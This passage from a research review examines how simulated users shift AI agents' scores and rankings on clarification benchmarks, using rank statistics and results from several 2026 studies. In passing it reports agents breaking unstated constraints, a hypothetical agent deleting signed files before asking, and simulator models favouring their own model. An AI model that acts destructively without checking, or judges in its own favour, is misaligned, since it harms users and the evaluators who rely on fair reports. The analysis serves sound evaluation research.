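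The formula implies a user who answers any question with the full task, and it depends on the agent then performing as if it had the complete task from the start. An agent that asked only about the file format would get the same credit as one that asked about the signed copies, even if it had already deleted them. The formula also leaves out the trouble models have when information arrives in pieces, which Laban and colleagues measured.

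The estimates vary greatly with what is unclear:

| What is unclear | Observed success | Estimated success | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% | 6.6 |
| Goal, missing | 12.5% | 36.6% | 24.1 |
| Context, ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% | 6.6 |
| Context, missing | 19.4% | 29.1% | 9.6 |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% | 3.1 |
| Constraint, missing | 0.0% | 3.2% | 3.2 |

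Agents succeeded on 76.5% of the complete tasks. When a constraint was missing, they finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke the unstated constraint every time. The small estimated gain implies that they asked for clarification in only about 4% of these runs (3.2 ÷ 76.5), assuming those runs had a typical F. The request probably looked complete to the agent, as it did when "users" replaced "users aged 18 to 34".

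No simulated user can affect the ask rate in this design, but the harness can. Averaged over the same five models, agents asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

The assumption about answers matters more for the estimated gains. Before the adjustment, agents did 12.5 points worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one. After it, they appear to do 5.0 points better. If real answers produced only half of each estimated gain, the success rates would be about 24.6% with a missing goal and 28.3% with an ambiguous one, so agents would still do worse with a missing goal. The order would reverse only if answers produced more than about 71% of the estimated gain in both cases. Measuring that share would require running the same tasks with a person or program that replies.

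## Whether agent rankings survive a change of simulated user

Changing the simulated user usually changes agents' scores, but not necessarily their ranking. If every agent gains ten points, the ranking stays the same. It changes only if the new user helps some agents more than others, or if chance variation in the scores reorders them.

### What can change the order

The score of agent a with simulated user u has five parts:

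score(a, u) = μ + α(a) + β(u) + γ(a, u) + ε

Here μ is the overall mean. The agent effect α(a) is how far agent a lies above or below that mean across all simulated users, and the user effect β(u) is how far user u raises or lowers every agent. The interaction γ(a, u) is what one particular agent gains or loses with one particular user, and ε is noise, which changes from one rerun to the next. The lead of agent A over agent B is then:

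score(A, u) − score(B, u) = [α(A) − α(B)] + [γ(A, u) − γ(B, u)] + difference in noise

The mean and the user effect cancel because both agents share them, and the difference in agent effects is the same with every user. Therefore, only the interaction and the noise can change the agents' order when the user changes.

In the archive task, suppose agent A asks three narrow questions, about the quarter, the archive and the auditor, and each uncovers a different one of the four blockers. Its question precision is 100%, its blocker recall is 75% and its Ask-F1 is 0.857. Agent B asks only "Is there anything else I should know?" A strict simulated user calls this irrelevant, so B scores 0. An obliging one replies with all four hidden facts, so B scores 1. Both users answer A's questions the same way, so switching users reverses the ranking.

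| Ask-F1 | Strict user | Obliging user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Agent B | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Average | 0.429 | 0.929 | 0.679 |

Agent A leads by 0.357 on average, but it wins by 0.857 with the strict user and loses by 0.143 with the obliging one. The interaction between agent and user shifts the average lead by 0.5 in either direction. Both agents have a 100% ask rate with both users.

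Measuring an interaction between agent and simulated user takes at least two of each. With only one agent, it is unclear whether a new simulated user helps agents in general or just that one. This limit applies to UserProxyBench, which held the agent fixed, and to the nearly 9-point range that Seshadri and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested how an agent's score changes with the model that simulates the user. Its 516 tasks involve everyday apps such as Amazon and Spotify, and the agent has to clarify a request, report that it is impossible, or get approval. A run counts as a success only if the agent completes the task and asks every required question. An agent built on GPT-5.5 scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the user, 41.8% with GPT-5.5 and 44.5% with GPT-5. Chance could explain much of this spread, since a score on 516 tasks has a standard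 error of up to 2.2 points.

The range of 5.3 points is smaller than the 6.8 points by which the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, beat GPT-5.5, but larger than GPT-5.5's 2.9-point lead over GLM 5.1. Neither comparison shows whether the agents would swap ranks, because GPT-5 might have raised all their scores equally. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test of clarification in computational science, also tried three simulated users with one assistant. Its two headline scores varied by 3.7 and 6.3 points, or only three and five of its 80 cases.

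### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Kendall's τ compares the agents two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Spearman's ρ uses the number of places d that each of the n agents moves:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

If the top two of five agents trade places, nine of the ten pairs keep their order, so τ is (9 − 1) ÷ 10, or 0.8. Two agents have moved one place each, so ρ is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9. Because the same swap gives different values, a τ from one study and a ρ from another are not directly comparable. Both statistics also ignore the size of the gap between neighbours, so a swap between two nearly equal agents lowers them as much as a swap between two neighbours that are far apart.

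Some agents would swap ranks if the evaluation were rerun with only the random seed changed. The noise band is how far agents move in such a rerun, and a change of simulated user must move them further than that to be evidence that rankings depend on the simulated user. Each simulated user may need its own noise band. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* distinguishes changes that alter the success rate from changes that only make runs less reliable.

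### Twelve companions and seven environments

Few studies measure a noise band, but *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) does so for 12 chatbots that offer emotional companionship. Each chatbot talked to 100 simulated people in each of seven environments, for a total of 8,400 conversations. Six environments each used a different model to play the people, and the seventh reran one of those six with a new seed.

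The simulated people hold material at three depths, from surface facts to feelings to deep vulnerabilities. They can reveal the deeper material only after the chatbot has earned it, for example by naming a feeling accurately without judging it. A chatbot that lectures loses some of its progress. Liu and colleagues call this a disclosure gate. A language model then scores each chatbot against a rubric, so the ranking measures the quality of the companionship, not whether the chatbot asks clarifying questions.

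In the rerun, ρ was 0.986 and none of the 12 chatbots moved more than one place in the ranking, so two pairs of adjacent chatbots must have swapped.

Liu and colleagues trained simulated users in two sizes, with and without explicit statements of what would unlock each piece of material. At both sizes, leaving out these statements moved at least one chatbot three places in the ranking, yet no chatbot's score changed detectably. When they instead prompted GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model, to play the user, scores rose by 0.521 points, but no chatbot moved more than two places and ρ was 0.972. In terms of the formula, GPT-5.1 had a large user effect and little interaction. The 0.521 is presumably an average, since an identical rise for every chatbot couldn't have changed the order.

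The three-place moves are weaker evidence than they look. If no single score changed detectably, the chatbots that moved probably already had similar scores. The noise band also comes from only one rerun, and a second rerun might have moved a chatbot by two places.

Changing the size of the simulated user gives clearer evidence. With the unlocking statements included, the 122-billion-parameter user reproduced the original ranking at ρ = 0.993, a difference of one swap between neighbours. The 35-billion-parameter user reached only 0.853. The sum of squared rank changes was about 42 for the smaller user, compared with 4 in the rerun. But the chatbots' scores showed no statistically significant change with the smaller user, so a designer who checked only the scores would have accepted it.

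### Rankings by task success

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) ranked 25 agents from six providers on retail and airline tasks from τ²-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer first, and GPT-5.4 then replaced it on the full set. A language model also judged every conversation, and its ranking of the agents correlated with their ranking by actual success at ρ = 0.94 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer and 0.93 with GPT-5.4.

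Each of these two figures compares two scores from the same conversations, so neither measures agreement between the customers. If GPT-5.4 had made weak agents succeed and strong ones fail, a good judge's scores would have matched those results, and the correlation would have stayed high. The correlation between the agents' success with one customer and their success with the other would show whether the customers agree.

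*GAUGE* shows that a high correlation can hide errors in ranking similar agents. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, the judge ranked the less successful one higher 31% of the time, compared with 0.9% for agents far apart. About 30% of the 300 possible pairs were that close, so the judge misordered roughly 28 of them despite a ρ of 0.94. Among the better half of the agents, which a developer is most likely to be choosing between, 55% of pairs were that close.

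*MIMESIS* (2026) reports a properly crossed test, in which three versions of an agent that differed in their training each faced the same nine simulated users, none of which had been used in the training. The three versions finished in the same order with all nine. If the order were random for each user, the chance of nine identical orders would be less than one in a million. However, the versions came from successive changes to one training method, so they may have dealt with users in similar ways, which would leave little room for their ranking to change with the user.

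The *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tests assistants that watch what a person does in apps and offer help unprompted. Its ranking of assistants also held when other models simulated the person. Most gaps between assistants are wide, with success rates ranging from 3.0% to 42.1% across seven models. The top two are 0.1 points apart, with a standard error of 1.0 each, so they can't be reliably ordered even with a single simulated user.

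The ranking by Kim and colleagues was much less stable. They replayed recorded coding sessions with five agents and multiplied each agent's success by a factor that fell as the simulated developer had to send more messages. When the opening request was detailed, the order was GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3. When it was brief, both Claude models moved ahead of both GPT models. This reversed four of the ten pairs, which gives a τ of 0.2.

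This pattern could come from the user, the tasks or chance. Brief requests leave more to ask about, but the two groups also contained different tasks, 26 in one and 32 in the other, and each agent attempted each task once. Giving every task both a detailed and a brief opening would separate these explanations.

### Rankings by satisfaction and judged quality

A ranking of agents by user satisfaction can survive a change of simulated user and still be a poor guide to task success. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 of the *GAUGE* conversations, and the agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of those they found satisfying. The failure rate for all 150 was 57.3%, so satisfaction did not predict success in this sample.

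Simulated users can also favour particular agents. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle other people's emotions, used Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as simulated users. Each gave a higher score to its own model, which resembles the favouritism Zhou and colleagues planted deliberately. When *EIBench* excluded the models that had scored themselves, the two simulators' rankings agreed at ρ = 0.93.

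The simulated users' rankings agreed more with each other than with people's ranking. People talked to the same models in pairs and chose the better one in each pair. Their ranking correlated at 0.82 with Qwen's and 0.70 with DeepSeek's. The two models people ranked highest were in the middle of both simulated rankings. Agreement between two simulated users therefore isn't evidence that either ranking is right.

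Zhou and colleagues' rankings of nine agents also show that simulated users can order the same agents differently. The SimulatorArena user misordered 6 of the 36 pairs and the Claude Sonnet 5 user misordered 10, so their rankings differ on at least 4 pairs and at most 16. The τ between the two rankings is therefore between 0.11 and 0.78.

Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, compared a simulated searcher's ranking of 12 search systems with one based on judgments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. On the 2023 collection, the rank correlation τ was 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.90. This means the simulated searcher put about 11 of the 66 pairs of systems in the wrong order, with an interval from about 3 to 23. On both the 2024 and 2025 collections, τ was 0.91, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.00.

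Much of the ranking error in 2023 was among systems of similar quality. For the six closest, τ was 0.33, with 5 of 15 pairs in the wrong order. In 2024, the corresponding τ was 0.87, with 1 of 15 pairs in the wrong order.

Removing the simulated searcher's persona didn't eliminate the agreement, but this offers limited reassurance about Ask-F1. The ranking comes from a language model's judgments of whether the retrieved passages are relevant, and what the searcher says in conversation has little effect on it. Ask-F1 depends more directly on the simulated user, whose replies determine which questions count.

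### Rankings by clarification

Very little of this evidence concerns clarification. None of these studies ranks a full set of agents by ask rate or Ask-F1, replaces the simulated user, and ranks them again. This gap is serious for Ask-F1 but matters little for the ask rate in a task-first test, where only noise can change the order.

ClarifyMT-Bench, the test by Luo and colleagues, allows a partial check of whether rankings hold, because every model reads the same replies from six kinds of user. After every kind of reply, GPT-4.1 asked again more often than Qwen-2.5-7B and less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five of the six possible pairs among these four models therefore kept the same order for every kind of user.

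The exception was Claude and Gemini, whose order reversed. Claude asked again more often than Gemini after a precise reply, by 12 points, but less often after a refusal, by 22 points. With about a thousand dialogues for each kind of user, chance can't explain a reversal that large.

The order is far less stable when the models are ranked by how often they make the correct move. After a precise reply, the model should answer, and Qwen did best at 97%, followed by GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude. After a vague reply, it should ask again, and the order was Gemini, Claude, GPT-4.1 and Qwen. Five of the six pairs reversed, for a τ of −0.67. The models' order by readiness to ask had barely changed, so those most ready to ask ranked highest after vague replies and lowest after precise ones.

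Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, introduced RegretBench, in which an assistant faces an ambiguous question and has to find out which meaning the user intends. Its main score is:

reward = 1 if the assistant settles on the right meaning, otherwise 0, − cost of the assistant's text − penalties

The penalties cover questions that target no real ambiguity, but also uncertain or contradictory replies from the user, over which the assistant has little control. Ta and colleagues tested two models with a cooperative, a vague and a contradictory user:

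| Simulated user | Questioning turns, Qwen 3.5 Flash | Questioning turns, Llama 4 Maverick | Success, Qwen | Success, Llama | Reward, Qwen | Reward, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 1.07 | 1.63 | 71.1% | 77.5% | 0.566 | 0.565 |
| Vague | 1.98 | 2.03 | 67.1% | 77.4% | 0.433 | 0.529 |
| Contradictory | 2.33 | 2.47 | 67.1% | 76.9% | 0.400 | 0.490 |

Llama asked more with all three users, so the ranking by questioning turns did not change. But its lead shrank from 0.57 turns with the cooperative user to 0.04 with the vague one, and a slightly larger interaction between model and user would have reversed the ranking there.

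Llama and Qwen tied on reward with the cooperative user, but Llama had a clear lead with the vague user. Qwen's reward fell by 0.132, of which 0.074 came from writing more text, 0.040 from settling on the wrong meaning more often and 0.019 from penalties. Llama's fell by only 0.036, almost all of it from extra text. The experiment compared only two models, so it can't show how a longer ranking would change with the simulated user.

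RegretBench also shows why the measures need separate rankings. With the cooperative user, Llama 4 Scout came fourth of 16 model configurations by success but fourteenth by reward, largely because it asked more questions and wrote more than most of the others.

Two other tests are relevant, though neither ranks agents by how well they ask. In the situation puzzles of *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), a player questions a judge who knows the solution to a strange story. Changing the model that played the judge altered the success rates and the number of turns, but the stronger of the four players stayed ahead. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) trained an assistant to help people work out what they want. This assistant stayed ahead of the best alternative under four changes to the simulated user, including two changes of model and one that made the user much more likely to go off on tangents. The same changes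 still had a substantial effect on scores, raising an untrained assistant's from 44.7 to as much as 50.5.

### When close agents swap

There is a strong case for trusting broad rankings of agents. They held across nine simulated users in *MIMESIS*, and mostly held when the judge changed in *Interactive Benchmarks*. There is also reason to expect them to hold for clarification. If the simulated user reveals one fact per question, an agent that asks one question about a task with four blockers can resolve at most a quarter of them, however generous the matcher is about wording. GPT-5.3 Codex was roughly in that position on HiL-Bench's database tasks, so no simulated user of this kind could have raised its recall close to Claude Opus 4.6's 61%. The argument fails only if the simulated user volunteers facts the agent didn't ask for, as in the archive example.

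Close agents are another matter. If the interaction and the noise each follow a normal distribution, with standard deviations σγ and σε, the chance that a single test puts two agents in the wrong order is:

P(wrong order) = Φ(−gap ÷ √(2 × (σγ² + σε²)))

The gap is the agents' true difference averaged over simulated users, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose σγ is 3 points and σε is 2 points.

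| True gap | One simulated user | One user, noise removed by many reruns | Four users, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 35% | 32% | 22% |
| 5 points | 16% | 12% | 2.5% |
| 10 points | 2.5% | 0.9% | Below 0.1% |

In this example, rerunning the test with the same simulated user hardly helps, because the same interaction between agent and user recurs in every run. Adding other simulated users helps more, unless they all share the same fault. Averaging the results from the two simulated users in *EIBench* would not have corrected for a preference that they shared with each other but not with people.

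How the agents ask also partly predicts whether their ranking will change with the simulated user. Two agents that ask similar questions will gain or lose together when the answering rule changes. The ranking is more likely to change if one agent packs its questions into a single message and the other sends them separately, if one rephrases after a refusal and the other gives up, or if one runs on the same model as the simulated user. On HiL-Bench's software tasks, GPT-5.4 led GPT-5.3 Codex by 2.4 points of Ask-F1. Both asked fewer than two questions per task with similar precision, so a new simulated user would probably affect their scores similarly. GPT-5.3 Codex led Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.3 points, but Claude asked three times as many questions and the simulated user refused most of them, so one that matched questions more loosely could easily put Claude ahead.
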